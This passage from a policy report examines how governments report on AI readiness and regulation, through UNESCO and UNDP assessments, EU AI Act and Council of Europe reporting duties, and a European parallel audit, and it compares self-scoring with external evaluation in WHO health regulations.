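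Reporting can also be a lot of work. The median respondent said ten people contributed to their country's reporting, but the average was 56 because a few countries involved up to 300. Respondents complained most about a lack of staff, difficulty collecting data, poor coordination between offices, and too many questions. Sediakina-Rivière and Saunders found at least eight topics on which countries were asked for the same information in different questionnaires.

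The AI questionnaires also have this problem. The periodic and readiness assessment questionnaires contain almost identically worded questions about whether the government plans to set up a national AI ethics commission.

The quality of the answers is a bigger worry for anyone comparing countries. Governments often gave no source for what they reported, and UNESCO's staff have no mandate to verify it. Some countries gave different answers to the same question in successive cycles, and the form had no room to explain the change. Some questions had different meanings in English and French, and some questionnaires had no standard definition of a "museum". Governments seem to want more checking than they get. Half the respondents favoured review by expert bodies, and only 16 per cent saw no need for verification.

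Few people outside UNESCO used the results. Fewer than a quarter of respondents had used any of the websites that publish the data, and UNESCO's governing bodies spent little time discussing the reports. For the three recommendations, UNESCO published combined findings but not the individual reports, so an outsider could compare two countries' answers only if both governments had published them. Germany did publish its AI report. Countries still told the evaluators that the work helped them take stock, set priorities and get different offices talking to one another.

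### How a readiness assessment works

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) sets out the questions for the voluntary studies. It starts with five general questions, followed by five "dimensions", most of which include both questions that need a written answer and questions that need a number.

| Dimension | Example of a written answer | Example of a number |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Whether the country has binding AI rules, and whether anyone has assessed how well they work | Score on a cybersecurity index |
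| Social and cultural | Whether a policy deals with the effects of AI on the environment | Gap between men and women in internet use |
| Scientific and educational | Whether courses cover both technical and ethical aspects of AI | AI patents granted per head |
| Economic | Whether a strategy deals with the effects of AI on jobs | Share of job vacancies that require AI skills |
| Technical and infrastructural | Whether the country helps to write AI standards | Data centres per head |

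One clear strength of the questionnaire is that more than twenty times, after asking about a law or policy, it asks whether anyone has assessed its efficacy and requests a link to the evidence. Aaronson found that nearly all the entries in the OECD's database lacked this information.

The questionnaire has very little on advanced AI. No question covers AI safety institutes or model testing. The closest question is whether regulators or courts can request information about AI systems and their inner workings. Teams may add material beyond what the questions require, but Britain could answer every question without mentioning its institute's tests.

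Many of the numbers come from existing data sets, and UNESCO can fill them in before the national team starts. The quality of these sources varies. The share of people with electricity comes from the World Bank, while the cybersecurity score comes from a blog post on Comparitech, a consumer technology website. For questions about policy, UNESCO refers teams to the OECD's database. A policy that a national contact point reported to the OECD may therefore reappear in a readiness assessment and look like independent confirmation. If a data set leaves a country out, the team may use local figures "even if not fully comparable". This makes sense for finding one country's weaknesses, but it makes comparisons between countries less reliable.

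UNESCO gives the following steps as an example, which its local offices can adapt to the country and the budget.

1. UNESCO selects a country after consulting its local offices, or a government asks for an assessment.
2. UNESCO secures high-level political support and sets up a national team. Ideally this includes the ministry in charge of AI, other ministries, academics, civil society and a company representative.
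3. A local consultant or partner organisation coordinates the team and puts its work together.
4. The government and UNESCO hold a launch event, where UNESCO trains the team and they agree on a plan.
5. At a workshop midway through, the team discusses what is missing. It may ask senior officials again for data that it could not get.
6. At a closing workshop, the team presents a draft to a wider group for comment.
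7. UNESCO publishes the final report, with a "roadmap" of next steps designed in consultation with the government.

Governments can return later for another assessment and measure their progress against the roadmap. UNESCO keeps the earlier documents for this purpose.

By November 2025 the assessments were under way in over 70 countries, according to a UNESCO (2025) statement to a UN commission on science and technology. Donors pay for many of them. Projects funded by the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, cover 15 countries, Japanese-funded projects cover 24, and one supported by the European Commission covers 18, though the lists may overlap. The Japanese money is for Africa and small island states in particular, so the choice of countries depends partly on what donors want to support.

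A country's absence from the list is therefore a poor guide to how much it is doing. Germany had no readiness assessment, but right after the Recommendation was adopted, its national commission for UNESCO asked a professor at the University of Innsbruck to study five of the policy areas, including data and gender.

### India's assessment

UNESCO and India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology launched India's assessment in February 2026, during the New Delhi summit. UNESCO produced it with the government's IndiaAI Mission, and the law firm Ikigai Law was the implementing partner, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). The team consulted more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society. The consultations took eighteen months and included meetings in several cities,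 according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), which also names the McGovern Foundation as a supporter.

Two of the reported findings are less impressive relative to India's population. India has about 16 per cent of the world's AI talent but nearly 18 per cent of its people, so it has slightly less AI talent per person than the world average. Indians have filed more than 86,000 AI-related patents since 2010, or about 60 for every million people. In its questionnaire, UNESCO asks for patents granted, a stricter measure because patent offices reject many applications.

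The assessment also found that India needs stronger legal frameworks, better coordination between national and regional authorities, and wider access to good data. India also needs to help workers through the changes AI brings and keep AI from increasing social inequality.

None of the findings that Digital Watch and CADE list is about India's AI safety institute or the testing of advanced models. This is as expected, since UNESCO's questionnaire does not ask about either. The omission is therefore not evidence that the institute is weak or that it is doing well.

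### What joint authorship gains and costs

The main advantage of writing the study with a ministry is that other departments are more likely to answer questions when a minister has approved the project. This is why UNESCO seeks political support at the start. An outside researcher has to rely on published documents or request information and wait for a reply. A ministry that helped write the recommendations may also be more willing to carry them out, because it can't dismiss them as the work of foreigners who don't understand the country.

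The drawback is some loss of independence. UNESCO calls for an independent consultant or research organisation to conduct each assessment, but also wants the ministry in charge of AI on the national team. Officials from that ministry can therefore influence the answers, comment on the draft and help shape the roadmap. In India, the ministry responsible for much of the policy under study also launched the results, at a summit the Indian government hosted. Even a scrupulous law firm would find it awkward to report in those circumstances that one of the ministry's programmes had failed.

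Joint studies can still be critical. Chile's study found that the country had no policies on AI and the environment, and too little information on how technology affects children, women and sexual minorities. But a ministry can admit to a missing policy fairly comfortably, since it can use the finding to ask for more staff or money. Admitting that a programme it paid for did not work is more embarrassing. UNESCO summarises findings from five countries and mentions no failed programmes.

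UNESCO publishes the assessments and had them peer-reviewed at a global forum in 2025, so they receive some outside scrutiny. Reviewers of a finished report can question its reasoning, but they will have trouble noticing what a ministry chose to leave out.

### Comparing Chile with India

The assessments of Chile and India both found weak coordination of work on AI, but the weaknesses differ, so it is hard to judge from them which country coordinates better. UNESCO reports that ministries in Chile did not coordinate clearly on data quality and governance, which made it hard for agencies to share information quickly and securely. In India, coordination was weak between national and regional authorities.

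The two findings use the word "coordination" for different problems. India is a federation whose states have their own governments and powers, while the Chilean ministries all belong to one national government. Each team's job was to report what seemed to matter most in its own country, so the findings don't show whether India's ministries coordinate better or worse than Chile's.

Numbers should be easier to compare, but UNESCO uses a different one for each country in its summary:

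- In Kenya, 17 per cent of people in rural areas have internet connections, compared with 44 per cent in cities.
- In South Africa, 15 per cent of the population has basic computer skills.
- Indonesia spends 0.2 per cent of its GDP on research and development.
- In Senegal, women make up fewer than 30 per cent of students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

Readers cannot rank the four countries from this list. The questionnaire asks every country for its gap between rural and urban internet use, so a reader could compare Senegal's figure with Kenya's. But UNESCO tells teams to take that figure from the ITU, where the reader could find it for both countries directly. The most comparable numbers are often those the assessments take from other sources. Most of the new findings come from the interviews and workshops, and these are the hardest to compare.

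### UNDP's study of 26 countries

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) runs its own series, called Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessments. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (July 2026) draws on 26 of them, completed between 2024 and 2026. Ten more were under way.

The two agencies' assessments are easy to confuse. For example, UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) is on UNDP's website, but its introduction begins with UNESCO's Recommendation. Anyone counting countries with a "readiness assessment" has to check which method each assessment used and avoid counting the same study twice.

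The 26 countries are in the study because their governments wanted an assessment and the work suited UNDP's priorities there. UNDP states that they are not a statistically representative sample. If 20 of the 26 had no officials able to check an AI system before buying it, that would not show that three quarters of the world's governments have the same problem, because a government that lacks such people is more likely to ask the UN for help. The study is also of little use for comparing two of the countries, because it examines patterns in how AI spreads through public services and markets and has no ranking, combined scores or country-by-country review.

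The study's title refers to its main argument, that readiness should be a diagnostic tool in countries where AI is already coming in through purchases, suppliers' platforms and individual programmes. UNDP argues that investigators should start with the AI a country already uses and work back to what is holding the country back, where it has become dependent on others, and which skills it needs to direct the technology towards public benefit. This differs from the usual view of readiness as preparation, in which a country writes a strategy, passes laws, trains staff and builds infrastructure before adopting AI.

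Suppose Norvia's hospitals have used the same appointment software for years, and in a routine update the supplier adds an AI feature that decides which patients are most urgent. Norvia has a national strategy, a data protection law and fast broadband, so it would do well on a list of preparations. UNESCO's questionnaire includes a question about whether there is a special approval process before the government buys an AI system. Norvia has one, but the hospitals never bought an AI system, so nobody used the process. The main obstacle to oversight is the old contract, which gives the health ministry no right to inspect the new feature. Investigators who began with the software in the hospitals would have a good chance of finding this.

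UNDP's approach differs less from UNESCO's than the title suggests. The 2021 Recommendation already described readiness as "a dynamic status", and UNESCO's questionnaire includes questions about procurement and whether policies work. But UNDP's approach does make a single readiness score harder to defend, because two countries with equally good laws, broadband and graduates may have bought very different systems on very different terms, and would need different things next. However, the more closely investigators follow what each country has bought, the less their findings will have in common from one country to the next.

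## How European states report under EU rules and the Council of Europe treaty

Some reporting is compulsory in Europe, whereas UNESCO's Recommendation is not binding and UNDP assesses only countries whose governments want an assessment. The EU's AI Act requires all 27 member states to report on the authorities that enforce it. A treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, will require its parties to report once it takes effect. EU governments have also answered a voluntary survey about their AI policies, which makes it possible to check whether compulsory reporting has produced more comparable information.

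| | AI Act, Article 70(6) | EU Coordinated Plan on AI | Framework Convention on AI, Article 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary | Binding on parties, but not yet in force |
| Who reports | Each member state | Each member state, through an OECD survey | Each party, with one report for the whole EU |
| On what | Money and staff of national authorities, and whether they are adequate | Policies for developing and using AI | Measures on the use of AI by public bodies and companies |
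| When | By 2 August 2025, then every two years | Once, in 2024 | Within two years of becoming a party, then "periodically" |
| To whom | The European Commission, which informs the AI Board | The OECD, working with the Commission | The Conference of the Parties |
| Public? | No duty to publish | Yes | Not specified |

### Money and staff under the AI Act

The AI Act leaves much of its enforcement to national authorities. Some check AI systems that are on sale or in use, and others oversee the organisations that certify them. According to the European Commission's *Article 70*, each member state had to report on these authorities' funding and staff by 2 August 2025 and say whether both were adequate. The next reports are due by 2 August 2027. The Commission passes the information to the AI Board, where the member states are represented, and the Board discusses it and may make recommendations.

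The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the EU's AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It did not change the reporting duty in Article 70. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) changes that article only in a paragraph about giving companies guidance and advice.

Roberto Viola, the European Commission's director-general responsible for digital policy, wrote to all 27 governments on 25 June 2025 to remind them of the first deadline, which was less than six weeks away. His letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Commission, 2025), is public because Estonia entered its copy in an open document register. In an annex, Viola asked governments detailed questions about which authorities they had chosen, under which law, and how they would avoid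 conflicts of interest. He covered resources in a single sentence, which repeats the Act's wording almost exactly and includes no template, units or definition of who counts as staff.

Suppose Norvia, an EU member, sets up one AI authority with 30 full-time staff. Estmark, another member, gives the work to ten existing regulators, such as those for banks and medical devices, which employ 2,000 people in total. Fifty of those people spend about 30 per cent of their time on AI, which is equivalent to 15 full-time posts. Estmark could truthfully report 2,000, 50 or 15 staff, so it could appear to have far more people than Norvia or half as many.

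Real governments were likely to face the same difficulty. Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, examined their preparations one week before the deadline and found that most were behind schedule. Many had not announced which authorities they would use, or had not yet put their choice into law. Governments that had not chosen their authorities would be unable to report how many people worked for them. In the few draft plans, governments tended to divide the checking of AI systems among several bodies, as Estmark does.

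In the Omnibus, the EU postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems. The reasons it gave included missing technical standards and national authorities that were not in place on time. The rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

No member state appears to have published its 2025 report on resources, though one may be in a national register, as Viola's letter was in Estonia's. Governments must make public which authorities they have appointed, but Article 70 doesn't require them to publish the reports on money and staff. Not publishing the reports may make an authority more willing to admit that it can't afford engineers, because the companies it supervises won't read about it. But unless a national auditor investigates, nobody outside government can tell whether two countries mean the same thing by "adequate".

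Even with a good template, the 2027 reports will be hard to compare with those from 2025. The Omnibus makes the EU's AI Office solely responsible for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority may therefore lose staff between the two reports because it has less to supervise. The change also moves more of the oversight of advanced AI, which worried governments at Bletchley, to a body that Article 70 does not cover. The Omnibus entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources" too, but the new paragraph does not require anyone to report on them.

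### The Coordinated Plan

The EU's Coordinated Plan on AI, launched in 2018 and revised in 2021, is a joint commitment by the Commission and the member states, not a law. The Commission paid the OECD to find out what governments had done to carry it out. The OECD published the first volume of its report, *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, in November 2025.

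The OECD began with published documents, then sent every government a survey that ran from July to October 2024. Some questions had fixed answers to allow comparison, and others were open-ended. Between September and December, OECD staff met officials online to clear up inconsistencies and ask about gaps. All 27 governments answered the survey and 23 gave interviews, a far better response than the OECD had received to the questionnaire on its own AI principles a few months earlier.

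OECD staff then wrote a note on each country and had its government validate it, so the notes are not independent assessments. They are public, including the one on Ireland. The answers varied greatly in depth, and Estonia supplied too little information for a full note, though this does not mean that it was doing little.

By December 2024, 24 of the 27 countries had adopted a national AI strategy and the other three were preparing one. Fifteen had a data strategy. Twelve had a dedicated budget for their AI strategy, while the rest paid for AI through individual ministries or general digital programmes. These facts are among the most comparable across the reporting systems, because every country answered the same questions with the same cut-off date. But they give little detail, and a country without a dedicated budget may well spend more on AI than a country with one.

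More than half of the governments said they had evaluated their AI strategies, but relatively few had published the results. Aaronson had the same problem when she looked for evaluations in the OECD's database. In its summary, *Tracking Europe's progress on AI*, the OECD suggests EU-wide indicators and benchmarks.

That summary also shows how easily such figures change when people repeat them. According to the full report, 15 countries had initiatives that use AI for environmental purposes such as saving energy and managing waste, but the summary gives the figure as "more than two-thirds", which would be at least 19. In the full report, 24 countries had AI initiatives in the public sector and 16 made the subject a priority in their strategies. The summary mistakenly gives 16 as the number of countries that launched initiatives.

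The plan is mainly about developing AI and getting people to use it, so the report contains little about dangerous models. One of its four themes is "Ensure AI technologies work for people", but the main findings under that heading are about schools, universities, training and attracting talent.

### The investment target

The plan also sets a target for public and private investment in AI across the EU to reach €20 billion a year by 2030. According to the OECD, progress towards the target is hard to monitor because governments do not label AI spending consistently in their budgets. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) came to a similar conclusion about the EU as a whole, and added that disclosure rules and definitions of AI differ between funding schemes.

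The OECD and the Commission estimated investment in AI without asking governments what they had spent. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the method. It takes spending on things like software, equipment and training from national accounts and multiplies each amount by the share that probably relates to AI. The shares come from data on patents, degree courses and the workforce. If a country spends €2 billion on software in a year and the share is 10 per cent, €200 million counts as investment in AI.

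Using this method, the OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* estimates investment in 2023 at about €257 billion, nearly thirteen times the €20 billion target for 2030. Private investors accounted for 73 per cent. The OECD wrote that the target "was largely met", which understates a result so far above the target and seven years early. The people who set the target probably had a narrower kind of investment in mind. Skills make up 41 per cent of the estimate and research and development only 13 per cent. The estimates run from €220 billion to €294 billion, a range wider than the target itself.

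The method makes countries easier to compare than adding up budgets does, because it applies the same definitions to all 27. It ranks Germany, France and the Netherlands as the largest investors, and Ireland as the largest per head. But most of this money is private, and none of the total is specifically for safety.

In May 2026 the European Commission (2026) gathered its joint work with the OECD on one page. The work includes the survey, the investment estimates and a second volume on how farms, hospitals, factories and transport firms use AI. The OECD published that volume in February, drawing on research literature, interviews and workshops rather than a survey of governments. The Commission says the AI Board is now using the survey results as a baseline for updating national plans. A second survey with the same questions would let readers compare each country's answers with its earlier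 ones.

### The Council of Europe's Framework Convention

Governments began signing the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The treaty is meant to keep the development and use of AI in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Two years later it had 21 signatures, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). Fifteen are from Council of Europe members, including Britain, Norway and Ukraine. The others are from Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States, Uruguay and the EU.

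A country that signs the treaty is not bound by it until it ratifies. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The Convention needs five, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. Once it has them, three months must pass, and it takes effect on the first day of the following month. If the other four ratifications all came on 15 December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

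The treaty, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), requires each party to report within two years of joining. On the timetable above, the first reports would be due by April 2029. After that, parties must report "periodically", but the treaty sets no interval. They report to the Conference of the Parties, made up of their own representatives, which decides on the format. The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, so a single party can delay a demanding questionnaire.

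Article 24 does not require anyone to publish the reports or check them. Each party must have independent domestic oversight of its compliance, and the Conference can make recommendations about how to apply the treaty. The Conference might also examine individual reports, but that depends on rules that nobody has written yet.

Some of the treaty's requirements would belong in a progress report on AI safety. Parties must have measures to identify and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law and, where appropriate, require systems to be tested before use. But the treaty excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A government could therefore omit an institute's tests of unreleased models and still file a complete report.

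### One treaty, two sets of duties for companies

Parties must apply the Convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party can either apply the Convention's principles and obligations or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice by the time it ratifies and may change it later.

Three signatories have made this declaration so far. Norway will apply the principles to companies, and Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will apply the principles through its own law, chiefly the AI Act. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) specifies that the EU will implement the Convention "exclusively" through EU law, so companies there should face no separate treaty rules. An early EU report could therefore describe rules for high-risk systems that do not apply yet because of the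 Omnibus.

Suppose that Norvia and Estmark have both ratified the treaty, and that a company in each country sells software that ranks job applicants. Norvia chooses to apply the treaty's principles and passes a law that requires employers to tell applicants about the software and lets applicants complain to a regulator. Estmark chooses other measures, publishing guidance and persuading 200 companies to sign a code of conduct. Two years later, Norvia reports 400 complaints, of which the regulator upheld 60. Estmark reports 200 signatories and no complaints.

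Both reports may comply with the treaty. Estmark must choose measures that suit the treaty's purpose and can't use them to weaken its existing human rights obligations, but the treaty doesn't define how strict the measures must be. Norvia has complaints to report because it gave applicants somewhere to complain, but a reader comparing the two reports would probably conclude that Norvia had the bigger problem.

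The choice was a compromise. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the published drafts and concluded that the negotiators had lowered protection, partly by deciding to regulate companies only indirectly. The committee that first studied the idea had seen advantages in a loose "framework" treaty because detailed rules might be premature, strict ones might hold back innovation, and more states would join if they could decide how to comply. Stoyanova also argues that abstract obligations are not necessarily weak. That may be true in court, where judges can work out what a broad principle requires in a particular case, but broad principles are less helpful to someone comparing reports.

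Because the treaty overlaps so much with EU law, only the EU will become a party, not its member states. One report will cover all 27 countries, so readers will be unable to compare France with Germany, for example, unless the EU breaks down its answers by country. A dispute about votes could still change this. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference, one for each member state. If it does not get them, the Commission is supposed to propose that the member states join alongside the EU, and each would then have to submit its own report.

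### Whether compulsion has helped

So far, the public cannot easily find any national resource report produced under the AI Act's binding duty, and the Convention has no Conference to receive reports. By contrast, every EU government answered the voluntary survey, which led to a published report with notes on individual countries.

Preparation probably explains the difference more than legal force does. The OECD had a budget, a common questionnaire and staff who asked officials follow-up questions, while governments had one sentence to work from in Viola's letter. The high reporting rate under the World Heritage Convention suggests that binding duties may still work better in the long run, but that convention dates from 1972, and the first deadline under the AI Act passed only sixteen months ago.

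Without changing the law, the Commission could improve the 2027 reports by asking every government for the number of full-time posts devoted to the AI Act, the money spent on them in one calendar year, and a list of the authorities included. Estmark would then have to report 15 posts and Norvia 30. Outsiders could check the answers if governments agreed to publish them.

A common form would not be enough for the Convention, because parties that have chosen different options have different duties to report on. But the Conference could ask every party what people can do if a private company's AI system has treated them unfairly, and how many people did so in the past year. Norvia and Estmark could both answer these questions, and Estmark's report would then include an explanation for its figure of zero.

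## What happens when outsiders check government reports

Governments can keep their AI Act reports on money and staff private, but a national auditor can ask ministries for the facts and publish them. Between May 2024 and December 2025, twelve national audit offices asked the same questions about AI in their own countries: the three Baltic states (Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania), Poland, Slovakia, Romania, Albania, North Macedonia, Italy, Switzerland, France and Israel. The Israeli office coordinated the work and announced the joint report, *Parallel Audit on AI* (EUROSAI, 2026), on 30 March 2026 (SAI Israel, 2026). EUROSAI is the European association of national audit offices.

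In a parallel audit, each country's audit office examines its own government, and a coordinator combines the findings. The auditors are independent of the ministries, but nobody from abroad repeats their work.

### How the audit worked

The offices suggested topics at a first meeting in May 2024, and each then voted for its priorities on a shared online form. They chose nine topics: national strategy, budgets, regulatory guidelines, infrastructure, digital maturity (mainly how well ministries manage and share data), information security, government projects, staff and skills, and software that handles the national language. The coordinators expanded these into a list of questions. They report "over 92" questions, but their appendix lists exactly 92.

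Some questions need a yes or no answer, such as whether the government has a specific budget for AI. Others need a number, such as how many cybersecurity incidents involving government AI projects were reported in the past year. The rest are open-ended, such as how the government deals with bias and discrimination.

To compare the open answers, the coordinators grouped them under common terms. For example, answers about impact assessments and about periodic audits both count as "risk management and continuous assurance". The coordinators can then add up answers from countries that use different vocabulary, but a form that an official fills in once counts the same as a yearly inspection.

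Governments can also leave things out when they answer open questions. Only one of six answers on bias mentioned human oversight of decisions. The other five governments may well require it but not have mentioned it, because none of the 92 questions covers it directly.

Some offices could not get answers to every question, and the questions that needed numbers seem to have been the hardest to answer. The published chapters give no figures for how many government AI projects had gone through a formal ethical risk assessment, how many used sensitive data, or what an average project cost. EUROSAI does not explain each gap, but some of its findings suggest reasons. Several governments spread their AI spending over many ministries, and half of those that answered had never surveyed the use of AI across government, so their officials may not have known how many AI systems they had or how many had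 been assessed.

### What the auditors found

The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages and numbers of responses in the report. The last row's percentages, 44 and 56, fit nine answers.

| Question about the government | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have a separate AI budget? | 5 | 6 |
| Has it published guidelines on AI regulation? | 5 | 5 |
| Does it have a body responsible for overseeing AI rules? | 9 | 0 |
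| Does it have guidance on bias, discrimination and privacy? | 6 | 2 |
| Must developers check public systems for bias before use? | 2 | 7 |
| Are there mandatory cybersecurity protocols and training for AI staff? | 3 | 7 |
| Are there privacy rules specifically about AI? | 4 | 6 |
| Can it monitor and evaluate the results of AI projects? | 4 | 5 |

Every government that answered had an oversight body, but half had published no guidelines, and only two required a check for bias before a system goes into use. Comparing the governments only on whether they had an oversight body would make them all look equally well prepared.

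The auditors received five budget breakdowns, which use different categories. One lists 49 per cent for high-performance computing, and another lists 83 per cent for indirect support linked to such computing. These could describe much the same spending under different labels. Regulation and governance, when listed, were usually among the smaller items.

Seven of nine governments said that AI had made the public sector more productive, and one more reported partial gains. If the same nine answered the questions about productivity and measurement, at least three reported gains with no way to measure them. Of the six governments with indicators for AI projects, five measured things like time saved, and only one measured security.

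Five of the six countries that answered the question about cybersecurity incidents reported none in the past year. The sixth reported one, a weakness in a chatbot that officials found and fixed before putting the chatbot into service. That country may simply have tested more carefully than the others.

Estonia's national audit, which EUROSAI reprints, shows that auditors can find errors in a government's own account. The ministry responsible for AI publicly listed more than 130 AI "solutions" in the public sector. The auditors sent questionnaires to 58 organisations, and 48 replied. Twenty of those had created AI systems, and together they had fewer than 30 in active use. Nobody had updated the ministry's list for two or three years, and it included systems that were no longer running. Specialists also doubted that several of the entries were AI.

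The two totals do not cover exactly the same organisations, and the smaller one is self-reported, so the ministry may not have exaggerated fourfold. But anyone who used the ministry's list to compare Estonia with Latvia would have reached a badly wrong conclusion.

The auditors also found that the ministry formerly in charge had never reported on how it was carrying out its AI strategies. It had promised a plan for shared computing infrastructure by September 2023. The next strategy moved that deadline back a year, but the plan still did not exist when the auditors checked. Without progress reports, readers can notice a missed deadline like this only by comparing one strategy with the next.

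### Where the comparison fails

EUROSAI acknowledges several of the limits. For example, some countries gave detailed figures for computing power, while others gave descriptions such as "thousands of processor cores". Nine of eleven governments had launched national programmes to build AI infrastructure, but the answers don't show which of them has the most capacity or whether it has enough.

Switzerland's AI strategy comes from the Federal Administration and may not apply to the cantons, which have their own governments. In the totals, Switzerland still counts as one country with a strategy, as does Estonia, where public administration is largely centralised.

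The auditors' powers differ too. Auditors in Albania, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Israel can examine both central and local government, though parts of this audit covered mainly central bodies. Italy's audit office works through regional chambers and was being reorganised. A country may have more failures on record simply because its auditors look in more places.

The coordinators caused other problems themselves. Their chart puts seven countries in the group with a dedicated AI strategy, but the text lists six with an approved one and says that Albania is still drafting its own. Lithuania, whose government never approved its 2019 draft, is in a separate group for unapproved drafts. Some percentages are also impossible. For example, the coordinators report that 60 per cent of nine governments were directing staff to AI training, which would be 5.4 governments.

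The report does not name the countries behind most of its findings. For example, five governments had an AI budget, but the report does not identify them. The appendix contains national audit reports from six of the twelve countries. A seventh was due by the end of 2026, and the audit offices of the other five countries had not confirmed that they would publish theirs.

The combined percentages make it hard to check the audit offices' own conclusions. The National Audit Office of Estonia (2026) announced that Estonian authorities were at "a fairly similar level" to the other countries in using AI. That may be right, but it can't be confirmed from the combined percentages. The National Audit Office of Lithuania's *International audit* (2026) emphasized a shortage of specialists and unresolved security problems, which the combined percentages support better.

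### How much of the audit concerns safety

Of the 92 questions, 19 are about regulatory guidelines and five about information security. That makes 24, or about a quarter, and it is a generous count of the questions on safety because it includes some about legal challenges and the date of an index. The other three quarters are mostly about adopting AI: plans, money, computers, data, projects, staff and language software. (The coordinators also examined how several international indices correlate, using scores that others had calculated.)

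None of the audit's questions contains the word "safety". None covers whether the government can test an advanced model, what it would do if a model helped someone make a weapon, or whether it has an AI safety institute. The auditors set out to examine how ready governments were to use AI, so the omission is not a fault, but a government could do well in the audit while doing nothing about the dangers discussed at Bletchley.

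### Self-scores and external scores in public health

The audit also can't show how much governments overstate their readiness, because the governments did not first score themselves on the same questions. Public health offers a better test. The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries and require each to report every year on its ability to detect and contain disease. Countries may also invite outside experts to score many of the same abilities, ideally every four or five years (Razavi, Collins and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities*).

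The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced these visits, called joint external evaluations, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa exposed problems with self-reporting. *Joint External Evaluation* (Bell, Tappero and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region. Of the countries assessed, 84 per cent had reported having public health contingency plans for ports, airports and border crossings, but visiting experts found such plans in 30 per cent. Every country had reported having a committee to coordinate the ministries involved, but the experts found such a committee in only a quarter of the countries.

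A government that wants an evaluation first scores itself on the evaluators' form. Eight to twelve foreign experts then visit for about a week, discuss 19 subjects with national officials and make field visits. The experts score each capacity from 1 to 5. They and the officials agree on the scores and on three to five priorities for each subject, and the final report is public. The scores are not fully independent, because the experts have seen the country's own scores and have to reach agreement with its officials.

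The yearly self-report can also take a good deal of work. In Sierra Leone, officials from health, agriculture, the environment and national security meet for two or three days, according to *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan*. Small groups discuss the evidence for each score, and all the participants then have to agree on it. WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention support the process, but the officials are still assessing their own work.

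*Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* (Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of self-reports with external evaluations. It covers 108 cases from 93 countries in which both fell in the same calendar year, between 2016 and 2023. WHO experts matched the indicators that measured the same thing, which gave 1,445 pairs of scores. On a scale from 0 to 100, countries scored themselves 13.2 points higher on average than the evaluators did. That is about two thirds of a level on the five-level scale, where each level is worth 20 points.

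| Period | External evaluations | Average excess of self-scores |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to January 2018 | 52 | 20 points |
| February 2018 to December 2020 | 31 | 8 points |
| January 2021 to June 2022 | 3 | Slightly more than before, but too few cases to rely on |
| July 2022 to December 2023 | 22 | 6 points |

The gap probably shrank partly because WHO had rewritten both forms. The first self-report did not use the five levels, and later editions define more precisely what a country needs to reach each one. Before that, an official might give a high score because a disease surveillance system existed, while a visiting expert gave a low score because the system did not work outside the capital. Different countries also took part in each period, so some of the change may not be an improvement.

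In the latest period, governments' own scores and outside evaluators' scores showed no statistically significant difference on 25 of 28 indicators. But with only 22 evaluations, a moderate difference could easily go undetected, and governments still scored themselves six points higher on average. In Europe the gap had widened again. Bishowkarma and colleagues are also WHO staff assessing WHO's own forms, though they report the remaining disagreements in detail.

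If every country added the same 13 points to its score, the ranking would be unchanged, so the average gap can't show whether self-scores put countries in the right order. *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations (IHR) core capacity scores* reports correlations of 0.51 to 0.79 between matched items. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rose together perfectly, and 0 that they had no linear relationship.) Self-scores are therefore a rough guide to which countries are stronger, but a poor way to separate two countries with similar scores. They are least reliable in the middle of the range, where Bishowkarma and colleagues found the widest disagreement.

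*Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations* (Tsai and Turbat, 2020) tested whether governments that face little public scrutiny exaggerate most, using 74 countries that had external scores. The external scores were generally 1 to 1.5 points lower than the governments' own on the five-point scale. Countries with higher human development, a measure that combines income, education and life expectancy, had about three times the odds of a large gap. Once the researchers took this into account, civil liberties made no clear difference. They think the gap arose mainly because officials in more developed countries interpreted the standards differently. The cause remains uncertain, because the later and larger study does not show the same pattern by income. Its gap was about 11 points in both rich and poor countries and 17 in the lower-middle-income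 group.

Self-scores also fell on every subject between 2016 and 2017, as the external visits were starting. Officials may have learned the stricter standard, or lowered their scores because they expected someone to check. A cut in funding could also have lowered the scores.

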